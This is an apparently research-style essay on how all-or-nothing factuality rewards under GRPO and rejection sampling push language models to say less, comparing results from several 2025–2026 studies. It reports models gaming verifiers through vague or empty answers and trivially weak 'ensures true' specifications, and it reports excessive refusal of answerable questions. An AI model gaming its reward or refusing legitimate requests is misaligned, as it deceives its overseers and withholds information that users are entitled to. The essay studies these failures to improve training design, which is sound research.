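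The real shift will differ if errors cluster or if long answers are more reliable per claim. A designer can measure it before training by sampling answers from the reference model, running the verifier on them, and comparing the lengths of the passing answers with those of the full sample.

The filtered model is the mild outcome, though, because it assumes that the model learns to avoid exactly the answers that fail. At the other extreme, suppose training can change how often the model abstains but not which of its claims are right. An abstention then earns 1, a 30-claim answer earns 0.042 on average, and the best odds of abstaining are

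$$\frac{0.02}{0.98}\times e^{(1-0.042)/\beta}$$

The model abstains about 12% of the time at β = 0.5, about 71% at 0.2, and over 99% at 0.1. As β falls further, it approaches always abstaining rather than the behavior of the filtered model.

Real models fall between these extremes, since they can learn to recognize some of their doubtful claims. But when β is small, even a low error rate can make always abstaining score higher. A model that always abstains has a KL divergence from the third model of −ln 0.02, or about 3.9, while the filtered model's is about 2.8. With β at 0.001, the penalty for always abstaining is only about 0.001 larger. Always abstaining therefore scores higher if the trained model keeps the filtered model's mix but still fails more than about one answer in 900.

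### One update of GRPO

The usual algorithm for this kind of training is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Chen and colleagues use. For each prompt it samples a group of answers and scores each one against the group. The score, called the advantage, is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where R_i is the reward of answer i and std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The update raises the probability of every token in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it for a negative one.

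If a group has four answers with five claims each and four with 25, and each claim passes with probability 0.95, the short answers pass with probability 0.77 and the long ones with probability 0.28. In a typical group, three short answers and one long one pass. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each passing answer gets an advantage of +1 and each failing answer gets −1. The advantage averages +0.5 for the short answers and −0.5 for the long ones, and the exact expected values are almost the same. The calculation doesn't use length, and a long answer that passes gets as much credit as a short one, but the model still moves toward short answers because more of them pass.

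Filtering these answers would raise the share of short ones from 50% to 74%. GRPO by itself would keep raising it, because the gap between the average advantages of short and long answers stays at about 1 or more while long answers pass 28% of the time, however rare they become. Without a KL penalty, the shift continues until the model no longer writes long answers. Long answers remain if their pass rate rises to match that of short ones, which requires the model to learn which claims to correct or drop.

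When nearly every answer fails, the few that pass have a large influence. For the model that abstains 2% of the time, about 60% of groups of eight contain no passing answer. Every advantage in such a group is zero, so the model learns nothing from it. If exactly one answer passes, its advantage is +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. A third of all passing answers are abstentions, so abstaining receives a third of the positive advantage although it makes up only 2% of answers. If the reference model never abstained, there would be no abstentions to reinforce, and the model could learn to say less only in some other way.

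Dividing by the standard deviation makes the lone success count for more. Liu and colleagues identify this as a bias toward very easy or very hard prompts, where nearly all the rewards are the same. The bias seems modest. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) simulated training on 6,000 prompts, each reduced to a single adjustable pass rate. The most extreme prompts accounted for 17.0% of GRPO's total update, compared with 14.3% without the division. The division also at least doubles the weight of a pass/fail reward against a fixed KL penalty, because the standard deviation of such a reward is never above 0.5. A given β therefore restrains the model less than the ideal formula implies.

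An experiment in mathematics suggests that a model will readily change the length of its responses when doing so raises its reward. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes a continuous score that fell with length even among correct solutions, from 0.92 for short ones to 0.61 for long ones. A model trained on that score shortened its responses by 35.2%. As the score was corrected more strongly for length, the reduction shrank to 4.2% and then became an increase, first of 12.8% and finally of 33.6%. However, the score was not all-or-nothing, and the task was not factual writing.

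### Dividing by the length of the answer

GRPO also affects length by averaging over the tokens in each answer, which divides the answer's advantage by its number of tokens. If a claim takes 20 tokens, a short answer in the example has 100 tokens and a long one has 500. Each token then gets a weight of +0.01 in a passing short answer and +0.002 in a passing long one. For failing answers, the weights are −0.01 and −0.002.

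Liu and colleagues point out that this favors short correct answers and long incorrect ones, because a long wrong answer gets a weaker penalty per token. They suspect this explains part of the growth in response length that others had read as a sign of better reasoning. They found the same division by response length in several popular implementations of PPO, the algorithm that GRPO is based on. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), high accuracy pushes toward shorter responses and low accuracy toward longer ones, but in GRPO itself the two roughly balance and the effect is small.

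Under an all-or-nothing reward they don't balance, because short answers pass more often. In the example, the average weight per token is +0.005 for short answers and −0.001 for long ones, so the update mostly promotes short answers and only slightly discourages long ones. Removing the division, as Liu and colleagues do in their version of the algorithm, makes the two pushes equal in size, but the preference for short answers remains because it comes from the pass rates. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) also notes that removing both divisions makes the updates noisier.

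These results come mostly from mathematics, where a longer response usually means more working. In a model that reasons before it answers, the token count includes the reasoning, so a response with few claims can still be long. Favoring fewer claims and favoring fewer tokens are separate effects, and a designer should measure both.

### What one error does to the claims beside it

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. In the example, a long answer that fails contains 1.7 wrong claims on average, and the update lowers the probability of the 23 correct claims too. A correct claim has an average advantage of −0.47 in a long answer and +0.58 in a short one, because the other claims in a short answer are more likely to pass.

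The model can still learn which claims are wrong, since a wrong claim always has an advantage of about −1.05, which is lower than a correct claim's in either setting. But a longer answer gives less information about each claim, and it also has more opportunities for error. Getting one claim right changes the reward only if all the others pass. The chance of that is 81% with four other claims and 29% with 24.

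*Breaking the Long Horizon* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compares training a model to write long reports with one reward for the whole document and with a separate reward for each paragraph, using GRPO for both. The paragraph rewards raised Qwen3-8B's score on a benchmark of research reports from 29.49 to 35.61, while the single reward raised it to 33.42. Human judges also preferred the reports from the model trained with paragraph rewards. Training on the single reward broke down around step 80 without a KL penalty, and was stable but leveled off early with one.

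More samples did not close the gap. When Xu and colleagues summed the paragraph scores and enlarged the groups to reduce noise, the result was 34.16. They conclude that the problem comes from sharing the reward, not just from its randomness. This is debatable for a sum of scores, because the contributions of earlier paragraphs should cancel out over enough samples. Their rewards were also graded, and measured relevance, coherence and fit to an outline instead of truth. The argument is stronger for an all-or-nothing reward, because the value of a correct claim then depends on all the other claims, however many samples are used.

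### Rejection sampling has the same tilt

A designer might try to avoid these complications by using rejection sampling instead of reinforcement learning. The reference model writes many answers, the verifier discards those that fail, and supervised training teaches the model to imitate the rest. No answer gets a negative advantage, so training never directly lowers the probability of correct claims because they appear beside an error. Kruszewski and colleagues show that this procedure also trains the model toward the filtered model, using the distance that penalizes giving passing answers too little probability. The trained model should therefore be less prone to collapse onto a few of them.

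But the discarded answers are still mostly the long ones. The surviving lengths follow the same pⁿ weighting, and the table of three cases applies to the training set unchanged. Training without negative examples may shorten answers further. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) compared two versions of a fine-tuning method, and the one trained only on correct responses produced shorter outputs than the one trained on both correct and incorrect responses. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) predicts the same for GRPO trained only on correct samples, because GRPO divides by length. Chen and colleagues did not try supervised training with their binary reward because many prompts gave answers that all passed or all failed, which made it inefficient to build a training set that way.

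Repeating the procedure shifts the model further toward answers with fewer claims. If its claims become no more reliable between rounds, each round multiplies the share of answers with n claims by pⁿ again. For a model with Poisson lengths, the average falls from 30 claims to 27 after one round, 24 after two, and about 10 after ten. The model that initially abstains 2% of the time abstains 32% of the time after one round and 92% after two.

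## Evidence that trained models say less

Wang and colleagues trained models on the all-or-nothing reward in 2025 and again in 2026, and counted the models' claims before and after training. The trained models made far fewer false claims, but they usually made fewer true ones too.

### Correct claims lost along with false ones

In the 2025 experiment, researchers trained two small open models, MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, without a KL penalty. After 140 steps, they tested both on three benchmarks. In FACTS Grounding, the model answers questions about a supplied document. In the other two, it works from memory, writing biographies in FActScore and answering broad factual questions in LongFact.

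In one version of the training, the judge graded only the final answer. In another, the model also condensed its reasoning into a summary, which the judge checked. The table gives results before and after training for the first version, with one column for the second. The numbers of correct claims are estimates, equal to the number of claims per answer times the share that are correct.

| Model and benchmark | Answers with no errors | Share of claims correct | Claims per answer | Correct claims per answer | Correct claims, version with summaries |
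|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B, FACTS Grounding | 35.0% → 82.3% | 85.2% → 95.4% | 14.2 → 6.2 | 12.1 → 5.9 | 5.1 |
| MiMo-7B, FActScore | 1.0% → 21.2% | 19.1% → 32.7% | 19.7 → 9.6 | 3.8 → 3.1 | 3.1 |
| MiMo-7B, LongFact | 32.0% → 43.0% | 84.7% → 90.5% | 23.3 → 15.9 | 19.7 → 14.4 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, FACTS Grounding | 47.1% → 82.4% | 83.6% → 92.6% | 8.5 → 4.5 | 7.1 → 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, FActScore | 5.0% → 44.0% | 28.7% → 52.2% | 16.6 → 5.2 | 4.8 → 2.7 | 6.1 |
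| Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 38.0% → 74.7% | 89.9% → 96.2% | 22.6 → 11.2 | 20.3 → 10.8 | 14.3 |

The number of correct claims fell in 11 of the 12 comparisons, by anywhere from about a sixth to more than half. For Qwen3-4B, the reward did the most damage where the model was already reliable. On LongFact, where about 90% of its claims were correct to begin with, it lost almost ten correct claims per answer and fewer than two false ones. Deleting the same number of claims at random would have removed hardly any more correct ones. On FActScore, where most of its claims were false, it lost about two correct claims and nine false ones.

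The exception is Qwen3-4B trained with summaries. On FActScore, its claims fell from 16.6 to 8.0 per answer, but its correct claims rose from 4.8 to 6.1. This is one result out of twelve, measured on 100 prompts, but it shows that a model can make half as many claims and still convey more correct information. Chen and colleagues, who kept a KL penalty, nearly matched this on biographies, where claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6 but correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

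On FACTS Grounding, the same model gave the training rewards and judged the answers, so some of the improvement may come from learning that judge's tendencies. A different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked answers on the other two benchmarks using web search, and the claim counts fell there too.

### Refusals that count as correct

The trained Qwen3-4B models refused about 30% of the FActScore questions, and the MiMo models refused about 20%.

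If none of Qwen3-4B's refusals contained a claim, they all counted as correct and account for about 30 of the 44 percentage points in the table. That would leave about 14% of its answers that made claims and got them all right, up from 5% before training. The answers that weren't refusals would average 7.4 claims, less than half the original number, so the model was refusing more and making fewer claims when it answered. This split is rough, because the MiMo model trained with summaries had an accuracy of only 10.0%, so either some of its refusals contained claims that the judge rejected, or it refused less than 20% of the time.

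The deduction for thin content was too small to prevent refusals. If a refusal passes in training as it does in the evaluation, it still earns 0.8 after the maximum deduction of 0.2. A detailed answer earns 1 when it passes and 0 when it fails, so it has to pass more than 80% of the time to earn more on average. Before training, Qwen3-4B's biographies passed 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues call overly brief, evasive answers a common failure in their experiments, and two further countermeasures didn't resolve it.

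Some of this caution may have come from the short questions in the training rather than from the all-or-nothing reward. On those questions, a right answer earned 1, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0, and the researchers think the caution learned there carried over to long answers. The models learned caution on short questions faster than they learned knowledge. MiMo's rate of wrong answers on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, dropped steeply in the first 40 training steps, while its accuracy hardly changed. Its accuracy rose clearly only after the error rate had leveled off.

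On the harder questions in SimpleQA, Qwen3-4B learned little except to answer less often. With only final answers graded, its wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 5.0% and its right answers from 2.7% to 0.7%, so it went from attempting almost three quarters of the questions to about 6%.

Refusal also depended heavily on the prompt. In a side experiment, half the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When the researchers left this instruction out of the test prompts, the model no longer recognized any unanswerable questions. A refusal rate measured with one system prompt may therefore be a poor predictor of how the same model behaves with another.

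### A comparison that changes only the reward

The 2026 experiment is a cleaner test because the researchers trained copies of the same model on the same 4,000 prompts and changed only the reward. Half the prompts came with a document and half were ordinary user requests. One arm, which Wang and colleagues call FACT-ONLY, used only the all-or-nothing reward. The other arms added rewards for detail, relevance or covering items on a key-point checklist, or used such rewards instead.

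The evaluation also used checklists, in which language models listed the information that a good answer to each test question should contain. Two judges then marked which points the answer covered. The table compares the untrained models with the FACT-ONLY arm. The first three rows are averages over FACTS Grounding, LongFact and two versions of FActScore, one with reference text and one from memory. CL-bench tasks require learning from supplied material and have their own checklists. The creative-writing score is how often a judge preferred the model's text to a fixed competitor's.

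| Measure | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers with every sentence supported | 0.214 → 0.412 | 0.206 → 0.512 |
| Coverage of the checklist | 0.459 → 0.334 | 0.364 → 0.163 |
| Factual sentences per answer | 16.0 → 11.7 | 19.4 → 8.6 |
| CL-bench | 0.126 → 0.090 | 0.064 → 0.017 |
| Creative writing, win rate | 0.208 → 0.108 | 0.046 → 0.016 |

The paper's main coverage figure gives credit to some answers with unsupported sentences, although the paper describes it as gated by grounding, which would normally mean that such answers score zero. If they did, average coverage could not exceed the share of fully supported answers, but untrained Qwen3-4B has an average coverage of 0.459 and only 0.214 of its answers are fully supported. The fall in coverage therefore reflects missing content, not a second penalty for the same errors.

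Qwen3-4B's average makes the loss of coverage look broader than it was. About 70% of the net fall comes from FActScore biographies written from memory, where coverage dropped from 0.39 to 0.04. The starting value of 0.39 looks wrong, because Qwen3-4B scored between 0.04 and 0.05 on this test after training on every other reward, including one based only on coverage, and the untrained DeepSeek model scored 0.05. Excluding this benchmark, Qwen3-4B's average coverage falls only from 0.48 to 0.43. The remaining loss is all on FACTS Grounding, where the number of factual sentences halved and coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.43. Coverage rose slightly on LongFact and on biographies written with reference text.

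The DeepSeek model lost coverage on all four benchmarks, but two rows in its column of the main table are probably swapped. The paper's per-benchmark results for the all-or-nothing reward average to 0.496 for full support, 0.223 for coverage and 8.9 factual sentences. The main table gives exactly these figures for a different arm, which also rewarded detail and relevance. If the rows are swapped, the all-or-nothing reward cut coverage by 39% instead of 55%, and the scores on CL-bench and creative writing fell to 0.025 and 0.024.

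These losses occurred despite the fixed penalty for answers too short to judge. The researchers had added the penalty because, in early runs, the DeepSeek model's answers became much shorter within a few training steps. Even with the penalty, the model's final answers had less than half as many factual sentences as before.

Qwen3-4B's win rate in creative writing nearly halved after training, which is harder to explain as caution about facts because a story has few facts to get wrong. The habit of writing less may have spread to prompts where it wasn't rewarded, but the training could also have damaged the model's writing in other ways, and the win rate can't distinguish between these explanations. The DeepSeek model provides little evidence because it won less than 5% of the time even before training.

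### When leaving things out improves the text

In summarization, a shorter answer can also be a better one. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, trained models to write one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. The reward was the logarithm of a verifier's estimated probability that the article supported the whole summary. This reward is graded instead of 0 or 1, but like an all-or-nothing reward, it scores the summary as a whole and gives no separate credit for the correct parts.

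With a weak KL penalty, the share of summaries that passed the verifier rose from 63.9% to 94.7%, and the average length fell from 21.7 to 17.7 tokens. With a stronger penalty and less random sampling, 83.2% passed and the average length was 20.1 tokens. The researchers also examined 60 cases where a summary's verdict changed during training, nearly always from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail, such as the reason for an arrest. In 13, it had replaced a detail with something broader, such as changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about astronauts.

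Yet human raters preferred the shorter summaries. They judged that 78.0% contained the important information, up from 61.6%, and that 61.0% were concise, up from 35.0%. Many details in the original summaries were unsupported, so cutting details removed less useful information. Raters found 27.3% of summaries fully supported by the article before training and 56.6% after. The verifier's figure after training was much higher, at 94.7%, so the model had learned to satisfy the verifier better than it satisfied people. On Reddit posts, where 94.1% of summaries passed before training, length fell only from 27.7 to 26.6 tokens.

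Roit and colleagues also compared model sizes, using the stronger penalty. A model with 220 million parameters ended up writing summaries half as long as the reference summaries, while models with 770 million and 11 billion parameters shortened theirs only slightly. They suggest that a larger reference model more reliably assigns low probability to uninformative summaries, which makes the KL penalty more effective.

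Large models can also learn to say less. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to describe images. In the baseline runs, the reward was a judge's single score from 0 to 10 for each description. The model quickly learned to invent less, but its descriptions became much shorter and omitted more, especially when the judge had no reference description. Without a reference, the model's score for stating the number of objects fell from 44.1 to 31.1. This is only indirect evidence of how a large model would respond to an all-or-nothing reward, because the judge could give intermediate scores.

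Wang and colleagues used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and most of what some of those models wrote in biographies was wrong. The best current models make far fewer errors, so the two tables don't show how large the losses would be for them.

### Judges are worse at noticing what is missing

Most of these measurements come from language models acting as judges, which are less consistent about omissions than about false statements. When *ClaimDiff-RL* compared two strong judges on the same descriptions, the rank correlation between their counts was 0.54 for invented content but only 0.33 for missing facts. When one of the judges had no human-written description to compare against, it found 0.44 missing facts per image instead of 0.80. An evaluation that gives the judge no list of expected content may therefore miss much of what was omitted.

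The 2026 experiment by Wang and colleagues did supply such lists, but its judges still disagreed in one case about whether coverage rose or fell. For Qwen3-4B's biographies written with reference text, coverage fell from 0.82 to 0.68 when scored by Gemini but rose from 0.36 to 0.53 when scored by GPT-OSS. The average of the two scores barely changed.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found a similar problem when they tried to reproduce five published training methods, none of which used an all-or-nothing reward for long answers. The choice of judge, the source of evidence and the number of claims that counted as full recall each changed the scores more than any method did. Removing irrelevant claims also lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for the methods that produced long answers. The 2025 experiment's estimates of correct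 claims include any irrelevant ones, so they may not closely reflect the amount of useful content.

Image captions can be checked without judges, because people have already listed the objects in large collections of photographs. Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, used these lists to train a captioning model and to measure what it left out. One of their rewards was the share of mentioned objects that were in the picture. A single wrong object only lowers this reward, whereas it would eliminate an all-or-nothing one, but neither reward penalizes omissions.

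Training on the first reward raised precision from 72.9% to 93.7%, but coverage, the share of the listed objects that the captions mentioned, fell from 71.3% to 20.6% despite a KL penalty. A second reward, which also counted missing objects, gave a precision of 93.2% and kept coverage at 70.2%, so the model could be accurate without leaving out most of the objects. The result comes from one training run per reward and covers only 80 kinds of object, but the gap in coverage is too large for a judge's inconsistency to explain.

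Two other papers describe shorter text, but the cause is less clear. *BalCapRL* (2026) reports that captions became shorter than the original model's when the reward had no term for length, and suggests that the model was avoiding errors too aggressively. In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a reward based on RadGraph-F1, a measure of overlap with the findings in a radiologist's report, led to very short reports. An F1 score penalizes omissions, so short output alone doesn't prove that a reward failed to penalize them.

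The closest match to an all-or-nothing reward with a reliable checker comes from formal verification. In the programming language Dafny, a specification states what a program guarantees, and a verifier tries to prove that the program meets all of it. A language model that writes the specification for an existing program chooses how much to promise. *Re:Form* (2025) reports that a model rewarded for passing this check exploited it by writing specifications so weak that any such program would satisfy them. *SpecRL* (2026) points out that the extreme case is "ensures true", which promises nothing and always passes. *SpecRL* therefore gives more reward to passing specifications that also rule out outputs the program could never produce.

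## Keeping the all-or-nothing reward and limiting the damage

Chen and colleagues make the strongest case for keeping the all-or-nothing reward, with a method they call binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR). When writing biographies, their trained model dropped most of its false claims and almost none of its correct ones. The reward gives no credit for detail, so the method relies on the rest of the training setup, especially the KL penalty, to keep answers informative.

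### The training pipeline

Chen and colleagues trained two open reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, in these steps:

1. They took prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, and kept those whose recorded answers contained checkable facts.
2. For each prompt, they searched Google using the recorded answer and stored up to ten web pages. They discarded prompts with fewer than three pages.
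3. At each update, the model in training wrote eight answers to each of 16 prompts.
4. For each answer, a keyword search picked the eight most relevant passages from the stored pages, each up to 512 tokens long.
5. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, checked the whole answer against the passages in one reading and gave it 0 for a contradiction and 1 otherwise.
6. GRPO updated the model, with a KL penalty of β = 0.001 for Qwen3-8B and 0.003 for Qwen3-4B.

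Runs typically lasted about 2,000 updates. The researchers stopped a run early if the model's score on any of ten tests of general ability fell by more than 10%.

The check takes little compute, but it is incomplete. Eight passages, totaling at most about 4,000 tokens, must provide the evidence for every claim in a long answer, and the stored pages come from a search based on what a different model wrote earlier.

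### Results against other training methods

Chen and colleagues compared Binary RAR with four other ways of training the same models. For supervised training, they generated eight answers to each prompt and trained on the one with the highest share of supported claims. For Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favor one answer over another, they chose the pair of answers that differed most in that share, considering only pairs whose lengths differed by less than 10%.

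The other two methods used reinforcement learning with graded rewards. One reward was a judge model's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10. The other was the share of supported claims, computed with VeriScore, which extracts the claims and checks each one.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B in percent. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard score a model's answers to open-ended requests by having a judge model compare them with other answers. The last column averages all ten tests of general ability, which also cover mathematics, programming and knowledge.

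| Training | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 18.7 | 61.6 |
| Supervised | 60.9 | 60.2 | 55.7 | 17.4 | 61.2 |
| Preference (DPO) | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 | 18.3 | 61.2 |
| Quality rating | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 | 18.0 | 60.6 |
| Share of supported claims | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 14.9 | 59.6 |
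| Binary RAR | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 17.9 | 62.2 |

On long answers, Binary RAR was only slightly more accurate than the reward for the share of supported claims. The large differences were in short answers and on AlpacaEval. For Qwen3-4B, however, Binary RAR did much better on long answers, cutting false claims from 66.2% to 37.7%, while the other reward cut them to 46.9%. The gap on AlpacaEval was smaller for this model, which scored 41.7 before training, 43.0 with Binary RAR and 38.4 with the other reward.

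The Binary RAR model wrote shorter answers on AlpacaEval. The score in the table adjusts for length, which could have hidden a loss, but the unadjusted win rate also held steady, at 59.4% before training and 59.3% after.

Nearly all of the 16 claims the model dropped from the average biography were false. Correct claims fell from 8.8 to 8.6, and false ones from about 21 to 5. If the model had dropped the same number of claims at random, only about four correct ones would have remained, so it must have learned something about which of its claims were doubtful.

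On short questions, the model learned to abstain. On PopQA, which asks about people and things of varying fame, it declined to answer 55.2% of the questions. Its wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, and its correct answers fell from about 20% to 18%. When the prompt required an answer, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so training hadn't erased the facts.

Chen and colleagues report in the 2026 version, published at the machine learning conference ICML, that Binary RAR reduced hallucination by 39.3% in long answers and 54.4% in short ones. These figures match the averages in the table, apart from rounding, so they aren't a further improvement. The 2025 abstract has smaller figures for short answers, 44.4% on PopQA and 21.7% on the science test GPQA, because it gives differences in percentage points. The ICML version also states the theoretical result that the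 method preserves the distribution of error-free answers. The average answer can still get much shorter under this result.

### Whether partial credit is easier to game

To support their case against partial credit, Chen and colleagues describe two ways a model could exploit a reward based on the share of supported claims. It could add true but irrelevant information or write high-level statements that are trivially true.

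An all-or-nothing reward removes the incentive to pad a flawed answer, but it gives the model more reason to be vague than a graded reward does. Suppose one claim out of ten is wrong, and the graded reward is the share of claims that are supported. Adding ten safe filler claims raises the graded reward from 0.9 to 0.95, but the all-or-nothing reward stays at 0. Replacing the wrong claim with a vague one raises the graded reward from 0.9 to 1 and the all-or-nothing reward from 0 to 1.

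In the researchers' test of the KL penalty with β at 0.001, the model produced brief, uninformative answers that reduced its hallucination rate and lowered its win rate on AlpacaEval. This contradicts the claim in the ICML version's summary for general readers that "Models can't cheat by giving vaguer or shorter answers."

Chen and colleagues also tried three rewards between the two designs:

- One gave 1 if at least half the claims had support and 0 otherwise. General ability still suffered, so a binary score isn't enough by itself.
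- Another gave the share of claims that the evidence didn't contradict. The model wrote correct but less relevant statements, and its AlpacaEval score fell.
- The last was the verifier's 0-to-10 rating, which the model exploited through style.

They conclude that the method works because it judges the whole answer and gives a binary mark. But none of the three variants required every claim to have support, so the comparison doesn't show how a strict all-or-nothing reward would have done in the same setup.

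The graded reward in the main comparison was also a weak baseline. It rewarded only precision, whereas the design by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues that inspired it also rewards detail and relevance. If the graded runs used the same β as the Binary RAR runs, the larger model fell sharply on AlpacaEval under the weaker penalty, while the 4B model lost much less under a penalty three times as strong. A stronger penalty might therefore have protected the larger model too.

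In 2025, Wang and colleagues compared an all-or-nothing reward with a graded one, the share of claims that were supported, and found little difference in their own setup. The graded reward gave slightly better accuracy per claim and a small advantage in the share of answers that were entirely correct. Whether the binary reward is better seems to depend on how each team trained its models and built the graded alternative.

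### Smaller gains in another team's runs

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained four models with Binary RAR as a baseline for their own method. They scored answers on five benchmarks with an F1 measure that combines precision with the number of supported claims, up to a target number, so a model can't score well by giving one safe sentence.

| Model | Before training | Binary RAR | Share of supported claims |
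|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.7 | 59.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.8 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 68.5 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.1 | 68.0 |

Only Llama-3.1-8B improved clearly, and the two rewards gave almost the same result on every model.

The biographies allow a rough comparison with Chen and colleagues. If 20 supported claims counted as full recall, their counts for Qwen3-8B would imply a rise in F1 from about 35 to 51. Luo and colleagues found an F1 of 39.9 before training and 40.1 after. Either Binary RAR changed their model much less, or it raised precision but reduced the number of correct claims. F1 can't distinguish the two because it combines precision and recall.

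This doesn't refute the original result, because researchers often tune a baseline less carefully than their own method, and the two teams used different evidence and judges. But the favorable claim counts come from only one team. Amatya and colleagues tested five other methods for improving factual accuracy and could not fully reproduce the published results of any of them.

### Why correct content survived in one experiment and not in others

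Chen and colleagues report almost no loss of correct claims in biographies, whereas Wang and colleagues' models lost more than half of their correct claims in some tests. The choice of model and the source of the prompts can't fully explain the difference, because both teams trained Qwen3-4B and half of the prompts in the 2026 experiment also came from WildChat. The training setups differed in several other ways.

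| | Chen and colleagues | Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Wang and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | β = 0.001 or 0.003 | removed | none listed |
| Early stopping for lost ability | yes | none reported | none reported |
| What makes a claim fail | a contradiction | lack of support | lack of support, though the judge could use its own knowledge for half the prompts |
| Deterrent to thin answers | none | deduction of up to 0.2 | fixed penalty for very short answers |
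| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000003 |

The KL penalty has the most direct evidence, because raising its coefficient β to 0.003 was enough to prevent the overly short answers. Chen and colleagues don't name the model they used in this test, but it was probably Qwen3-4B, because their main Qwen3-8B run used 0.001 and kept its AlpacaEval score. If so, a β of 0.001 was safe for the 8B model but too weak for the 4B model. A KL penalty doesn't guarantee that content survives, though, since the captioning model of Nguyen and colleagues lost most of its coverage despite having one.

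Early stopping probably mattered least. The final Binary RAR models scored less than 5% below their starting point on every test of general ability, well within the 10% limit. The rule did end the run that used the share of supported claims as its reward after 1,000 updates, which probably made that graded reward look better than it would have after a full run.

Failing a claim only when the evidence contradicts it should also protect correct detail that the evidence doesn't cover. Amatya and colleagues provide some evidence of how often a strict rule could reject such detail. Two of them checked 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, the automatic verifier was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. Passages from a person's Wikipedia article supported only two fifths of the claims that a web search supported.

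Missing evidence can't explain all the correct claims lost under the strict rule. In FACTS Grounding, a correct answer draws on a supplied document, so its claims should have support there. Yet Wang and colleagues' MiMo model lost more than half its correct claims on that benchmark, a larger share than on either of the other two.

The last candidate is the share of claims that were correct before training. Chen and colleagues counted claims in biographies, where about 70% of the original claims were false, so a model that drops its doubtful claims has many false ones to remove. On FACTS Grounding, about 85% of the claims were correct before training, so even a moderately selective model would have dropped mostly correct ones.

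The 2025 experiment by Wang and colleagues partly tests this explanation, because it used the same reward on both kinds of task. The table shows the number of correct claims after training as a percentage of the number before.

| Trained model | Biographies | FACTS Grounding | LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B | 83% | 49% | 73% |
| MiMo-7B, with summaries | 82% | 42% | 73% |
| Qwen3-4B | 57% | 59% | 53% |
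| Qwen3-4B, with summaries | 127% | 55% | 70% |

Three of the four models kept the largest share of their correct claims in biographies, as the explanation predicts. The other, Qwen3-4B without summaries, lost about the same share in biographies as elsewhere. Low starting accuracy therefore seems to help preserve correct claims, but it isn't enough on its own. It also doesn't explain why Binary RAR preserved the score on AlpacaEval, which includes many requests besides biographies.

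The learning rate is another possible cause, at least for the 2026 results. Amatya and colleagues reproduced KnowRL, a method that gives a reward of 2 for a correct short answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Every run with the published learning rate ended with the model refusing to answer, as did every run without an initial stage of supervised training. Runs that changed the rate and kept the initial stage avoided this, even though the reward was the same.

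No study separates all these explanations. Chen and colleagues varied only the strength of the KL penalty, and they measured the effect with AlpacaEval rather than by counting correct claims. Four training runs on one model could test each rule for failing a claim with β at 0 and at 0.003. Counting correct claims both in biographies and on a task where most claims are correct from the start would then settle much of the question. For now, the KL penalty and the low starting accuracy of the biographies are the best-supported explanations, and the lenient rule is a plausible third.

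### Choices for a designer

A designer who keeps the all-or-nothing reward should test several values of β on their model, starting with 0.003, and count the supported claims at each one. If the reference model abstains 2% of the time, the KL penalty for always abstaining is at most 3.9β, which is about 0.004 at β = 0.001 and 0.012 at β = 0.003. A penalty this small compared with a reward of 1 may slow the drift toward short answers over 2,000 updates, but it doesn't make detailed answers the best choice, and a longer run could still end in short ones.

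A much larger β would restrain the model more reliably, but it would limit the gain in accuracy. At β = 0.5, a model whose answers originally pass 10% of the time would pass only about 45% of the time, even with ideal training. The penalty also gives the least protection against short answers that the reference model already writes often, because shifting toward them increases the penalty only slightly.

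A stopping rule should include a direct measure of content. Eight of the ten tests that Chen and colleagues used cover mathematics, programming, reasoning, knowledge and exact instructions, and a model could do well on all of them while leaving facts out of its long answers. Only AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard could reveal such a loss, and their judges have no list of what each answer should contain. Counting supported claims on a fixed set of prompts would be more sensitive, and measuring coverage of a key-point checklist would be better still because it doesn't count filler.

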